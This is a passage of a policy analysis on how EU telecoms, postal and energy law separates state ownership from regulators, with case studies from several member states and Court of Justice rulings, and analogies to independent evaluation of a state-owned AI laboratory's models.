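A Polish law of 24 August 2006 let the prime minister dismiss the head of the telecoms regulator at any time and for any reason. Poland also removed the head's fixed term and the short list of grounds for dismissal from its telecoms law. According to EUbusiness, the Commission connected these changes with ownership because the Polish government controlled large shareholdings in several telecoms companies. The prime minister could therefore dismiss a regulator who ruled against one of those companies.

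The Estonian complaint was that the owner of a company was awarding frequencies to it. Poland's problem was different, since it had a separate regulator. The remedy there was to restore the fixed term and the limited grounds for dismissal, rather than to transfer shares.

In January 2008, 17 months after the law, the Commission decided to take Poland to the Court of Justice. Profit.bg's *EU to Act vs Poland and Luxembourg Over Telcos*, relaying a Reuters report, quoted an EU source who attributed the problem to a lack of regulatory independence. Poland clashed with the Commission over the same office again in 2020, when the government cut short another head's term.

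Luxembourg received its first warning in the same round of cases in January 2008, and its remedy was the smallest. The government reorganised its media and communications department to separate regulation from management, and the Commission closed the case, according to Converge Digest's *European Commission drops telecom cases*. If both jobs stayed under one minister, this was the least demanding separation that the Commission accepted, and it is hard to reconcile with the Court's 1993 ruling on the French directorates.

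### The same rule in post

The EU adopted an almost identical rule for postal services in 2008, when it amended the Postal Services Directive (97/67/EC). The amended Article 22 requires each member state to designate one or more regulators that are legally separate from and operationally independent of the postal operators. States that keep ownership or control of a postal company must ensure "effective structural separation" between regulating and owning, as in telecoms. A user or operator affected by a regulator's decision must be able to appeal to an independent body.

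An earlier French dispute shows why postal services needed the rule. Many businesses in France paid specialist firms to sort and bundle their bulk mail before handing it to La Poste, the state-owned postal operator. These firms had to accept La Poste's prices and technical conditions because it had a legal monopoly on delivering the letters, but it also competed with them in preparing mail. In October 2001 the Commission found that France had breached the Treaty because no independent body fully checked those prices and conditions. The ministry responsible for La Poste checked them instead. In 2005 France put its telecoms regulator in charge of supervising postal services.

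That case, like the Belgian telephone case, concerned harm to competitors. But postal regulators also monitor the quality of the operator's own service, and a state that owns the operator may judge it too leniently. Suppose a government has promised that 90% of letters will arrive the next day and its postal company manages 80%. Both the company and the minister who has to answer for the delays would want a generous way of counting.

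The Postal Services Directive partly addresses this by taking measurement away from the operator. Under Article 16, external bodies with no links to the universal postal service provider must measure its performance at least once a year, under standardised conditions, and the results must appear in a published report. In practice, a panel of volunteers posts test letters to one another and records when they arrive. The letters look like ordinary mail, so the operator cannot pick them out for faster treatment.

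This is closer to evaluating an AI model than approving telephones was. The state owns the product being tested, and the measuring body reports how well it performs, not whether a rival may enter the market. The separation clause and the measurement rule also protect against different failures. An independent regulator can be misled if the operator supplies all the data, and a regulator that belongs to the owner can ignore an accurate figure from external testers.

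Postal delivery is much easier to measure than an AI model's dangerous abilities, because everyone agrees on what it means for a letter to arrive on Tuesday, and a tester can post one without the postal company's permission.

### What new EU laws could change

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would repeal the Code, according to the Commission's *The functioning of the European Electronic Communications Code* (2026). This would remove Article 6, the telecoms clause, so the duty to separate owners from regulators would continue only through provisions in the new Act. It would be worth preserving the article's application to states as owners and its coverage of ministries that do regulatory work under another name.

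The new Act would be a regulation, which, unlike a directive, applies directly in every member state, and this would save a good deal of time. Only three member states met the December 2020 deadline for adopting the Code, and the last did not finish until August 2024. But the Estonian and Romanian governments fell short partly because they had to take companies or tasks away from a ministry, and they would still have to do that under a regulation.

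The Commission's report also suggests deleting Article 77 of the Code, on "functional separation". This article lets a regulator order a dominant telephone company to put its network and its retail business into separate units. No regulator has ever used it, and deleting it would not affect the separation of regulators from owners.

The Commission plans an EU Delivery Act to modernise the postal rules. If the Act replaces the Postal Services Directive, it will need to keep both the separation clause in Article 22 and the external measurement required by Article 16. The measurement rule may be easier to overlook because it looks like a technical detail about delivery times.

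### Choosing between the remedies

Transferring the shares to another ministry is the fastest remedy because it requires no buyer or new institution. It also leaves technical experts where they are. But the government as a whole keeps the same interest in the company. A finance ministry may even care more about dividends than the communications ministry did, and it usually has strong influence over other bodies' budgets.

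Moving the regulatory tasks takes longer, because staff, files and legal powers have to move too. The ministry also loses influence over decisions it may see as policy, which helps explain the resistance in Romania and Lithuania. But this remedy gives more protection if the tasks go to a body outside the ministries, because then neither the owner nor its cabinet colleagues make the decisions.

Creating an agency works only if it receives all the relevant tasks and its head can keep the job after an unpopular decision. Romania's agency was missing some of the tasks, and the head of Poland's agency did not have enough job protection. A government with a national AI laboratory could quickly copy the Slovak remedy by transferring its shares in the laboratory to the finance ministry and leaving the evaluator under the digital ministry. This would meet the standard that the Commission applied in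 telecoms, but the cabinet that paid for the model could still pressure the minister in charge of its evaluator.

| Remedy | Country | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the shares to another ministry | Slovakia | Transferred 34% of Slovak Telekom from the transport ministry to the economy ministry | Commission closed the case in January 2008, two to three years after it began |
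| Sell the shares, then keep them under another ministry | Estonia | Tried to sell 51% of Levira; the finance ministry later controlled the company | Sale still unfinished in June 2014, 33 months after the case began; the state kept the company |
| Reorganise the regulatory tasks | Luxembourg | Separated regulation from management in its media and communications department | Commission closed the case |
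| Strengthen a separate agency | Romania | Put ANCOM under parliamentary control, but left spectrum work and two companies with the ministry | Commission closed the case about ANCOM in November 2010 but escalated the separation case |
| Restore the regulator's protection from dismissal | Poland | Had removed the fixed term and limited grounds for dismissal in 2006 | Commission decided to go to court in January 2008, 17 months after the law |

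## Two public bodies under one state: the energy ownership rule

A company that runs a high-voltage grid handles requests from power stations to connect to it and decides where to build new lines. If its owner also owns power stations, the company has a reason to favour them. For example, if a new cable to a neighbouring country would let in cheaper electricity, households would pay less but the owner's power stations would earn less, so the grid company might use further studies to delay the cable. Like the telephone operators that approved equipment, the grid company controls something its owner's competitors need, even though it isn't a regulator.

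Under EU laws of 2003, an energy group had to run its grid through a legally separate company with its own management, but it could still own that company. According to the European Commission staff note *The Unbundling Regime* (2010), those rules did not achieve effective separation. In 2009 the EU adopted new electricity and gas directives that restrict who may own a grid, an approach known as ownership unbundling.

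### What an owner may not hold

Nobody who controls a company that generates or supplies energy may also control a grid company or exercise any right over it, and the same ban applies in reverse. These rights include voting, appointing board members and holding a majority of the shares. The rule allows a purely financial interest, so a power producer may keep a 20% stake in the grid and collect dividends, but it may not vote. The ban also applies across gas and electricity, so the owner of a gas supplier may not control an electricity grid.

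The European Commission makes exceptions where an owner clearly has nothing to gain from steering the grid. Its *Ownership unbundling* (2013) describes SEPI, a Spanish state holding company that was the main shareholder in the electricity grid and also controlled a coal-fired power station. The plant produced about 0.14% of Spain's electricity, under a regulated scheme that gave it priority on the grid. The Commission did not object, provided the plant stayed small and regulated.

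A grid that already belonged to an energy group in September 2009 can stay in the group under much more detailed rules. The grid company may not share computer systems, auditors or even a security gate with the rest of the group, and it needs a compliance officer approved by the regulator. The Commission concluded in 2014 that most of these rules worked in practice, according to the *Status Review on TSOs Unbundling* (2016) by CEER, the association of Europe's energy regulators. Even so, ownership unbundling is far more common in electricity. CEER's *Status review TSO/DSO unbundling* (2024), a survey of 24 countries, counted 27 electricity grid companies under that model in April 2022 and eight that had stayed in their groups.

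### The special rule for states

Many governments owned both a grid and power stations. If the state counted as a single owner, they would have had to sell one or the other, or rely on the more detailed rules. Article 9(6) of the 2009 electricity directive gave them another option. When the owner is a state, two separate public bodies "shall be deemed not to be the same person or persons", so one ministry can hold the grid and another the power stations. The rule is now in Article 43(5) of the 2019 electricity directive.

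A private group cannot satisfy the rule by putting its grid and its power stations in separate subsidiaries, because the law would treat the holding company as the owner of both. In a 2010 note, the Commission tried to narrow this difference between public and private owners by saying that the two public bodies "must be truly separate" and must not be under the common influence of a third. The state has to show that its law guarantees this separation and that it follows the law in practice. But almost every ministry is to some extent under the influence of a head of government, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly the Commission interprets "common influence".

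### How certification works

Slovakia moved its telecoms shares to another ministry after the Commission complained. In energy, by contrast, *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) requires a company to obtain certification before the state can designate it as a grid operator.

The company applies to the national regulator and submits documents showing who controls it, who appoints its board, and whether it has the staff, money and equipment to run the grid. The burden of proving that it meets the rules is on the company. Under the 2009 rules, the regulator has four months to produce a draft decision, and if it misses that deadline, this counts as a favourable draft decision. The Commission then has two months to give an opinion on whether the draft complies with the ownership rules, or four if it consults ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The national regulator makes the final decision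 within another two months.

The regulator must take "utmost account" of the Commission's opinion but normally has some freedom to disagree. It must publish the opinion with its decision, so anyone can see where the two differ. Certification can be reopened if ownership changes or if the regulator or the Commission suspects a breach.

By 2016 the Commission had published more than 100 opinions. CEER, whose members are the regulators who run the procedure, called it burdensome but efficient. According to CEER, one problem the Commission kept finding was a lack of separation between ministers where the state owned the companies.

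### The Dutch ministry with a veto

According to the Danish regulator, DERA (2012), Denmark's Energinet.dk was the first grid company in Europe to be certified, subject to conditions. In its opinion on that case, the Commission accepted that two ministries could be separate enough "under certain circumstances". It examined those circumstances more closely in a Dutch case.

The Dutch state owns TenneT, which runs the country's high-voltage grid, and the finance minister manages the shares. In 2016 the Ministry of Economic Affairs managed the state's gas interests. The state owned all of EBN, an oil and gas company, and 10% of the gas trader GasTerra, in which EBN held another 40%. That spring ACM, the Dutch regulator, sent the European Commission a draft decision certifying TenneT to run a planned offshore grid.

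ACM relied on the Dutch constitution to argue that the two ministries are separate. Each minister is personally and politically responsible for the shareholdings their ministry manages. Neither minister can instruct the other, and the prime minister cannot instruct either of them. The division also applies to every official in the two ministries. In its 2016 opinion, *Certification of TenneT TSO B.V. (as TSO for the offshore grid)*, the European Commission agreed that this was enough separation.

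It then asked what powers the Ministry of Economic Affairs still had over TenneT. In 2013 it had objected to the ministry's powers to approve TenneT's supervisory board appointments, bylaws and "special" investments. The Netherlands abolished the power over appointments in January 2014 and was consulting on a bill to abolish the power over bylaws, but the power over special investments was still in force. The ministry could not forbid TenneT to build a line, but TenneT could not recover the cost of a special investment through its charges unless the ministry considered it necessary. TenneT was therefore unlikely to build such a line without the ministry's approval.

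ACM replied that other rules already stopped TenneT from discriminating between grid users, and that approving investments did not amount to controlling the company. The Commission rejected both arguments. The ban covers "any right" over a grid company, so a rule against misusing such a right does not make holding it lawful. The law also did not define a special investment, so the ministry might be able to decide on TenneT's ordinary business. The Commission urged ACM to refuse certification or make it conditional on abolishing the approval power within a set time.

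The ministry had a legitimate reason to check expensive projects, since customers pay for them, but a body that owned no gas companies could do this instead. A ministry that owned an AI laboratory could have similar power over a formally separate evaluator if, for example, it had to approve the computing time for each round of tests.

The case also exposed a weakness in the procedure. ACM had certified TenneT's onshore grid in December 2013, noting that the ministry had agreed to take steps to change the law on investments. Two and a half years later, the government had drafted an amendment but not formally proposed it.

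### Lithuania, Poland, Estonia and Finland

Lithuania's Energy Ministry was responsible for the gas grid company Amber Grid, but it also controlled Klaipėdos nafta, which owned a third of the gas supplier Litgas. Because of that stake, the regulator followed the Commission's opinion and certified Amber Grid in April 2015 on condition that the ministry act within 12 months to move the Litgas shares to a company it did not control. The parties signed the transfer in October 2016, almost 18 months after the certification, according to the National Energy Regulatory Council's *TSO unbundling* (2015, later updated). The regulator confirmed in December 2016 that Amber Grid complied. It had already issued the company an open-ended licence, so the delay apparently did the company little harm.

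Before certification, Poland amended its law to move the management of the grid companies to the Economy Ministry, because its Treasury Ministry controlled most of the state's shares in companies that produced and traded energy. As evidence that the two ministries were separate, CEER notes that each minister had independent powers and was legally and politically accountable for them, that neither could instruct the other, and that the prime minister could not give them orders about energy transmission. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on the electricity grid company PSE in April 2014, and the Polish regulator then issued the country's first certificate, according to URE's *The President of Energy Regulatory Office granted the first certificate of independence*.

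In 2026 Poland's state-owned gas grid company, GAZ-SYSTEM, became the first to go through the certification procedure for a hydrogen network. The Commission again gave a favourable opinion (URE, *Hydrogen market*, 2026). ACER had also supported certification but advised the regulator to monitor closely whether GAZ-SYSTEM stayed independent of other energy companies (Mondo Visione, *ACER Supports Certification Of The First European Hydrogen Transmission Network Operator*, 2026).

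Estonia put energy production and supply under its finance ministry and the grid under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. The grid company, Elering, says it was certified in January 2014. The economic affairs ministry's stake in the broadcasting company Levira caused a conflict of interest, but its ownership of the grid did not, because the ministry had no power stations to favour.

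Finland came closest to the limit of what the rule allows. Its finance ministry was responsible for the electricity grid company Fingrid, while the Prime Minister's Office was responsible for state companies that produced and supplied energy. The prime minister was therefore directly responsible for one side of the conflict. The Commission accepted this arrangement too, in January 2014. CEER explains that each Finnish ministry makes its own decisions within its field.

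### Can two ministers in one cabinet be independent?

The practical argument for the rule is that it lets a state keep companies it has good reasons to own, while making favouritism harder. Two ministries have different officials, files and goals. A finance minister who held back the grid to help another ministry's power stations would damage a company in their own charge. In a coalition, the two ministers may belong to rival parties. An official who receives an improper request can also cite the law against it.

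Critics can reply that both ministers answer to the same head of government, who in many countries can replace them. A prime minister who wants to protect the state's power stations does not need to give a formal instruction. A remark after a cabinet meeting may be enough, and it leaves no document for a regulator to find. In the Netherlands, the evidence that satisfied the Commission was mostly about who could legally give orders to whom. That evidence is useful when ministers disagree, but it reveals little about what they do when the whole cabinet wants the same thing.

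The Energy Community, which extends EU energy law to neighbouring countries, has taken this objection seriously. The Energy Community Secretariat's *Opinion 01/2026* (2026) concerns MEPSO, North Macedonia's electricity grid company. The energy ministry owns MEPSO, while the government as a whole, which includes the energy minister, owns ESM, the country's main electricity producer.

The Secretariat accepted that the ministry and the government were two distinct bodies, but said formal separation was not enough. It described the minister's membership of the government as a continuing problem. A new problem arose in July 2025, when the energy ministry took over the shares in MEPSO from the transport ministry. The energy ministry also makes energy policy, including measures that affect power producers, so its officials had more reason than the transport ministry's to interfere with the grid.

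The Secretariat asked the national regulator to impose safeguards inside both the ministry and the company:

- The officials who manage MEPSO's shares should have no access to energy policymaking and take no part in it. Ukraine had created a separate department for this purpose, and Moldova had appointed a deputy minister.
- MEPSO's supervisory board should be able to act independently of the state. The ministry appoints all seven members, and only two count as independent. In the Secretariat's practice, a majority should have no ties to the state and should come through a public selection procedure.
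- The compliance officer, who monitors conflicts of interest and the handling of confidential data, should also be independent. The supervisory board appoints this officer, so a board that depends on the ministry weakens both safeguards.

The Secretariat also wanted to stop confidential information from passing between the two sides, including through support staff. Balkan Green Energy News reported that in an earlier case in Montenegro, where the finance ministry controlled the grid, the Secretariat had told the regulator to examine possible interference by the government or the prime minister.

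These measures would limit how much pressure a minister could pass on to the grid company, but they would not stop the head of government from pressuring the minister. The energy sector has some protection against this, because a power producer that cannot get a connection knows it has lost business and can complain to a regulator, and the Commission reviews the ownership arrangements from outside the state. When a safety evaluation is lenient, as when a telephone test is lenient, no one is in a similar position to complain.

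Dividing the roles this way would do little to make oversight of the joint European laboratory independent. Even if one commissioner were responsible for the laboratory and another for the AI Office, they would still make decisions collectively, much like the ministers in North Macedonia's government.

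## Protecting a regulator from instructions, dismissal and budget pressure

A government can pressure a separate regulator through dismissals, appointments, instructions and money. It can also pass a law so detailed that the regulator has little left to decide.

*The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities and the European Union Energy Transition* (Kaschny and Lavrijssen, 2023) explains that the EU's 2003 energy rules protected regulators only from the industry, and that the EU extended the protection to pressure from public bodies in 2009. It did so because, according to the preamble to the 2009 electricity directive, regulators had frequently been hampered by a lack of independence from government and by too little power and discretion. In the same year, the EU amended its telecoms rules, which had mainly separated regulators from operators, to shield regulators from politicians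 as well.

The electricity directive does not define independence, so the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the word its ordinary meaning in *Proceedings brought by Prezident Slovenskej republiky* (2020). Under that meaning, a public body is independent of another body if it can act completely freely in relation to that body, shielded from instructions and pressure.

### Dismissal by merger

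In May 2011 Spain appointed Bernardo Lorenzo Almendros as president of its telecoms regulator, the CMT, and Xabier Ormaetxea Garai as a member of its board. They had six-year terms, which the law allowed to end early only for listed reasons, such as a conviction for an intentional crime, permanent incapacity or a serious breach of duty. Two years later parliament merged the CMT with the competition authority and the regulators of energy, post, railways and several other industries. In September 2013 the government appointed new people to lead the merged body. On 11 October it dismissed Lorenzo and Ormaetxea, with effect from 7 October.

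Both challenged their dismissals in the Spanish Supreme Court. They argued that none of the listed reasons applied and that the government had neither explained the dismissals nor opened disciplinary proceedings. The government also had a reasonable case. According to the preamble of the Spanish law, a single body would bring economies of scale and treat the network industries consistently, and EU law lets each state organise its own regulators. The Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the merger or the dismissals broke the Framework Directive.

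In *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), which lawyers usually call Ormaetxea Garai, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the merger, provided the new body met the directive's requirements of competence, independence, impartiality and transparency and firms could appeal against its decisions. But the court ruled that the merger alone could not end the two men's terms. The directive allows a government to dismiss a regulator's head or board members only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job that national law set in advance, and a reorganisation does not change whether they meet them.

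The judges were also concerned about regulators still in office. If a government could immediately remove even one board member for a reason not in the law, people could reasonably doubt the regulator's neutrality. EU Law Radar's *Case C-424/15, Ormaetxea Garai* quotes a warning from an earlier judgment on Hungary's data protection authority that the threat of early removal could lead to "a form of prior compliance with the political authority". Lorenzo and Ormaetxea therefore did not have to prove that the government had disliked their decisions.

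A state may still reorganise its regulators during their members' terms. It may even end those terms early if it has rules to ensure that this does not harm the members' independence. The judges did not say what the rules should be, but one possibility is to let sitting members finish their terms before replacing them, as Spain did in its previous reform in 2011. Spain made no transitional arrangements for the two men in its 2013 reform.

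*Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) reports that the same merger abolished Spain's competition authority, which had imposed more than €450 million in fines in its last year. The judges did not suggest that the merger was a punishment. Still, reorganisation is an attractive way to remove a regulator that has made powerful enemies, because the government can give a reason unrelated to the regulator's decisions. A government that disliked a report on its own AI model could likewise fold the evaluator into a larger digital agency and say it was saving money.

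Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the European Electronic Communications Code, keeps this rule in telecoms law. The government must make a dismissal public when it happens and give the dismissed person its reasons. A minister can still invent a reason, but must commit to one that a court can check. Under electricity law, board members can similarly lose their posts during a term only for misconduct or because they no longer meet the electricity directive's conditions.

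### Who appoints the head

Until 2017 Slovakia's directly elected president appointed and dismissed the chair of the energy regulator on the government's proposal. An amending law then gave both powers to the government. It also made the economy ministry a party to the proceedings in which the regulator sets charges for the larger regional electricity networks. The government argued that it was fully responsible for energy policy, in which the president had very limited powers. The president replied that the changes undermined the independence that EU law required. He challenged them in the Slovak Constitutional Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

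Slovakia had in effect gone back to the arrangement it had before the 2009 directive. The judges held that this was not in itself a breach, because the directive does not name the body that must appoint the head of a regulator, so a government may do it. But national law must strictly limit that power, and the government must use objective criteria that the law lists in full and that others can verify.

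The Slovak government said it met this standard because the chair had a six-year term and a salary fixed by law, and could be removed only on listed grounds. The judges could not consider those rules because the Constitutional Court had not mentioned them in its question, and they left that court to check the rules.

The ministry could also take part in the proceedings on charges. It could submit evidence, comment and appeal like any other party, but the regulator had to remain free to disagree, and its decisions could not depend on the ministry's approval. This was more sensitive than the judgment suggests. The Slovak state owned 51% of the groups that ran the three large regional networks, so a ministry representing the public interest could be discussing the income of companies in which the state was the main shareholder.

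The president also alleged that in 2017, before the law changed, the regulator had cancelled decisions under government pressure and replaced them with ones the government wanted. The judges had no information about how the regulator took decisions in practice, so they made no finding on the allegation. A government that appoints a sympathetic chair may not need to apply pressure. A fixed term makes it harder to punish the chair later, but it does not correct a biased appointment.

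Article 57 of the 2019 electricity directive partly closes this gap. Governments must now choose board members by objective, transparent and published criteria, in an independent and impartial procedure that checks their skills and experience. Rizzuto's *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities* considers the Slovak ruling seminal and sees in EU law a general model of an independent regulator against which courts can measure national arrangements. The model gives governments considerable freedom to decide who appoints board members, but sets much stricter requirements for the appointment procedure.

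### Laws that make the regulator's decisions for it

The 2009 rules forbid regulators to seek or take instructions from a government when carrying out regulatory tasks. In telecoms, only an appeal body may suspend or overturn their decisions. Energy ministers may still issue general policy guidelines, but not on matters the directive reserves for the regulator, such as network charges.

Several of the main disputes have been about legislation. A law goes through a public procedure and applies to everyone, so it looks more legitimate than a minister's phone call. It can also be more effective, because an official can refuse an improper request but has to obey the law.

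An early example came from Germany in 2007, when parliament amended the telecoms law so that "new markets" would in principle escape regulation. Deutsche Telekom was building a fast broadband network at the time, and the German state still owned almost a third of the company, directly and through its development bank. The amendment could have allowed Deutsche Telekom to keep rivals off the network. The regulator could intervene only under conditions set by the law, and it had to pay particular attention to encouraging investment and innovation.

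In December 2009 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Germany in Commission v Germany (C-424/07). As the Court recalled in the Spanish case, the regulator has wide discretion to assess, case by case, whether a market needs regulation. Germany's general exemption took much of that assessment away from it. Kaschny and Lavrijssen conclude from the judgment that a legislature may not settle in advance how a regulator must balance competing interests. The Commission did not have to prove that parliament had acted to protect the state's shares, which would have been difficult because encouraging investment in broadband was a good reason for a law.

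Belgium lost two similar cases over energy. In 2009 the Court found that the government had interfered in matters reserved for the regulator. According to Kaschny and Lavrijssen, governments may not fix network companies' profit margins or their options for depreciation (how quickly they write off the cost of equipment), both of which strongly affect what customers pay. In 2020, in Commission v Belgium (C-767/19), the Court objected to codes of conduct and technical regulations that set operating requirements and the conditions under which the regulator worked.

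Judges may have good reason to stop a government from writing technical rules. If a ministry writes the conditions for connecting a wind farm to the grid, the regulator can only check whether the wind farm meets them.

The Italian government and parliament intervened in a decision their regulator was already making. The European Commission had begun enforcement action in 2007 over Italian laws that, according to EU Law Radar, effectively closed the television market to newcomers. As part of the reforms that followed, the telecoms regulator organised a contest in which suitable broadcasters could win frequencies free of charge. A minister suspended the contest, and parliament then cancelled it and replaced it with a paid auction.

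The Court of Justice held in Europa Way (C-560/15, 2017) that the Framework Directive did not allow parliament to cancel the regulator's procedure in these circumstances. If politicians can stop a contest halfway through, applicants have good reason to lobby them and ignore the regulator. The auction may well have been the better policy, since the public would have earned something from a scarce resource, but a legislature that wants an auction can change the policy for future awards.

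### Can a parliament be the regulator?

A parliament can also bypass the regulator and take the decision itself. Belgium's parliament did this with discounted telephone services for people such as pensioners on low incomes. It determined by law that the discounts were an unfair burden on the operators that provided them, which allowed those operators to be compensated from a fund that other operators would pay into. The Belgian state held a majority stake in Belgacom, the main provider. Base and other rivals challenged the law.

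In Base (C-389/08), decided in 2010, the Court of Justice held that the telecoms directives did not in principle prevent a parliament from acting as regulator. The directives do not specify which bodies must regulate, but a parliament that takes on the role has to meet the same requirements as an agency, including competence, independence and impartiality. Those affected by its decisions must also have an effective right of appeal to an independent body. The Court left it to the Belgian Constitutional Court to check whether parliament had met these requirements.

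A parliament would often find these conditions difficult to meet. Most of its majority supports the government that owns the company, its members are rarely specialists, and many courts cannot review the merits of a statute as they would an agency's decision. The Base ruling also applied the telecoms rules from before the 2009 amendments on political pressure. The Court of Justice reached a very different result when it considered the powers of parliaments in energy under the stricter 2009 rules.

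### Germany's democratic objection

Germany's Energy Industry Act let the federal government issue ordinances on how the energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had to calculate network charges. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had to approve them. The ordinances were very detailed. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* mentions rules on the price indices for revaluing old equipment and on benchmarks for interest rates. The regulator decided each company's case using methods the government had chosen.

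In July 2018 the Commission announced that it would take Germany to court because the country's energy regulator did not have full discretion over charges and conditions of access (DW, *EU refers Germany to court over energy laws*, 2018). Germany, supported by Sweden, defended its system on constitutional grounds. Voters elect parliament, parliament authorises the government to make ordinances, and the ordinances bind the regulator. Germany argued that this chain gives the regulator's decisions democratic legitimacy, and that letting the agency choose its own methods would break it. It also argued that choices about matters such as the move to renewable energy belonged to the legislature.

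Germany also argued that an ordinance is a general law, not an order in a particular case, so the regulator still made each decision without instructions. It added that the EU's rules on charges were too vague to guide an unelected agency, so national law had to fill the gap. If the EU legislature wanted to give independent bodies such power, Germany argued, it first had to define their tasks precisely.

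Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, advising the Court of Justice of the European Union, rejected all of this. The directives require regulators to decide independently of "any political body", which includes parliament, and they make no exception for general laws. He connected this rule with ownership, because in many countries the main energy company is the former state monopoly and the government may still hold shares in it. If politicians can influence how charges are calculated, they can favour that company. Prescribing a method is at least as useful for this as giving the regulator an instruction, because a small change in the permitted rate of return affects every bill.

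The Court agreed on 2 September 2021, in Commission v Germany (C-718/18), ruling that neither the government nor parliament may restrict the powers that the directives reserve for the regulator. According to White & Case, the Court answered the democratic objection by pointing out that the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted the directives, so the regulator applies goals and criteria that already have a democratic basis. National politicians also keep some influence, because parliament or the government may appoint the regulator's leaders and parliament may scrutinise its work. Anyone affected by a decision must be able to challenge it before a body independent of the parties "and of any government", according to paragraphs of the judgment included in the EU fundamental rights agency's summary, *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021).

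The judges also replied that the regulator's powers are executive and depend on a technical and specialist assessment of facts. In their view, EU rules limit its discretion enough to keep it from making political choices.

Legal scholars have found this the least persuasive part of the judgment. Kaschny and Lavrijssen cite Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Kaisa Huhta, who called the Court's view of the EU rules an "exaggeration" and "unconvincing". Under those rules, charges must reflect costs, avoid discrimination and encourage efficient use of the network. Regulators must also promote security of supply and a sustainable market. These aims can conflict, and EU law doesn't rank them.

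The Dutch gas network shows why the ranking can be political. As households switch to electric heating, fewer customers remain to pay for the pipes, and those who remain often cannot afford to switch. The Dutch regulator, ACM, has allowed the gas network operator Gasunie to write off its pipes sooner and include the cost in current charges. This spreads the cost over more customers before they leave, but makes gas more expensive now. An engineer's estimate of how long the pipes will last does not determine who should pay for them.

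White & Case add that German courts have allowed the Bundesnetzagentur broad discretion. The courts ask whether another method would have been "clearly superior", which a company can hardly prove. With parliament excluded and the courts deferring, the regulator might face very little control. Clean Energy Wire reports that the law firm BBH warned of a "super-agency" that would make and apply its own law. BBH had an interest in the outcome because it advises companies that the regulator supervises, but that does not invalidate the concern.

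The Court's reply is strongest where the legislature has clearly set the goal and the agency has to establish facts. Much of an AI evaluator's work is of this kind. Testers can find out by experiment whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, and a parliamentary vote cannot change the answer. But how much of that risk to accept in return for a useful model is a political question. Elected politicians have a good claim to answer it by setting the danger threshold, preferably before anyone knows how the state's own model will score.

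### A judgment without immediate effect

The ruling changed little at first. On the day of the judgment, the Bundesnetzagentur (2021) said it would help the government evaluate the decision and limit legal uncertainty during the transition. It kept applying the German ordinances in the meantime. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had decided in 2019 that the ordinances would remain in force until the legislature replaced them, even if they broke EU law. The court reasoned that the directives only distributed powers between authorities, so they gave individuals no rights specific enough to rely on.

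Germany's old rules stayed in force, so it had less reason to hurry than France had after losing the telephone cases. Germany amended its energy law in December 2023, more than five years after the Commission announced the court action. The amendment let the regulator set the methods itself and phased out the old ordinances.

Slovenia's government has had the same argument with its Energy Agency, over how to calculate electricity network charges. The *Letter to SI Energy DG* (2025) cites the German judgment in that dispute and describes decisions on charges as the exclusive job of independent regulators, which neither governments nor legislators may restrict.

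### Money and staff

Even a regulator that nobody can dismiss or instruct needs money to pay its staff. If that money were part of a ministry's budget, officials could freeze recruitment in the middle of an investigation. The 2009 telecoms rules require regulators to have separate annual budgets, which governments must publish. According to the preamble, the money should allow regulators to hire enough qualified people. The electricity directive of the same year also gave regulators control over their spending.

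Article 57 of the 2019 electricity directive separately requires that a regulator have all the people and money it needs to work effectively and efficiently. Member states must also have rules on conflicts of interest, and board members must keep information confidential after they leave. To balance this autonomy, states may have an independent auditor check the regulator's accounts at the end of the year.

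Under these rules, politicians still decide the size of the regulator's budget. According to the preamble to the 2009 electricity directive, parliament can approve a regulator's budget without harming its autonomy. That autonomy covers how the regulator spends the money, so parliament can still vote a smaller sum the following year. The regulator would then have to argue that the sum was inadequate, and neither directive gives a figure or formula for an adequate budget.

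In a related dispute, Italy's telecoms regulator objected to its government's general limits on public spending. It could cite the Framework Directive's preamble, which says regulators should have "all the necessary resources" in staff, expertise and money (quoted in EU Law Radar). In 2016 the Court of Justice accepted that such limits could apply to a regulator, as long as they did not undermine its independence or prevent it from doing its job. A general savings programme is less suspicious than a cut aimed at one agency, but it can be just as damaging to a small technical body that competes with industry for engineers.

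One alternative is to charge the companies the agency supervises. In DHL Express (Austria) (C-2/15), the Court of Justice held in 2016 that a state may require all postal providers, including those that provide no part of the universal service, to help finance the postal regulator (summarised in New Law Journal's *EU*, 2016). The ruling matters for independence because it lets a state collect the money from many payers, while a levy only on universal service providers might in practice fall on the former state monopoly alone.

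A levy also has risks. If companies paid in proportion to their turnover and the state-owned operator had 70% of the market, that operator would provide 70% of the regulator's income, and a decision that reduced its sales would also reduce the regulator's budget. The company cannot withhold a compulsory levy in protest, but if a minister sets the rate every year, the government has as much influence as it would have over a grant. A rate fixed by law for several years would give better protection.

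### What EU law requires in each sector

The guarantees differ considerably between sectors. Electricity regulators have the most, and a 2024 directive gave gas regulators very similar protection. Telecoms law sets a shorter minimum term of office but has stricter rules on publishing dismissals. Apart from its separation rules, the Postal Services Directive contains almost nothing to protect regulators from political pressure, so a postal regulator relies mostly on national law for protection against a minister who wants to replace its head. In the table, "No" means that the sector's EU directive does not expressly require the guarantee.

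| Guarantee | Telecoms | Electricity | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal separation from operators | Yes | Yes, and from all other public and private bodies | Yes |
| Ban on seeking or taking instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transparent selection of the head or board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed term | At least three years | Five to seven years, renewable once | No |
| Dismissal only on grounds set in advance | Yes | Yes | No |
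| Public dismissal decision, with reasons given to the person | Yes | No | No |
| Separate annual budget and control over spending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adequate staff and money | Yes | Yes | In the preamble only |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for the head or board | No | Yes | No |
| Appeal against decisions to an independent body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

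## What studies measured about ownership and regulatory independence

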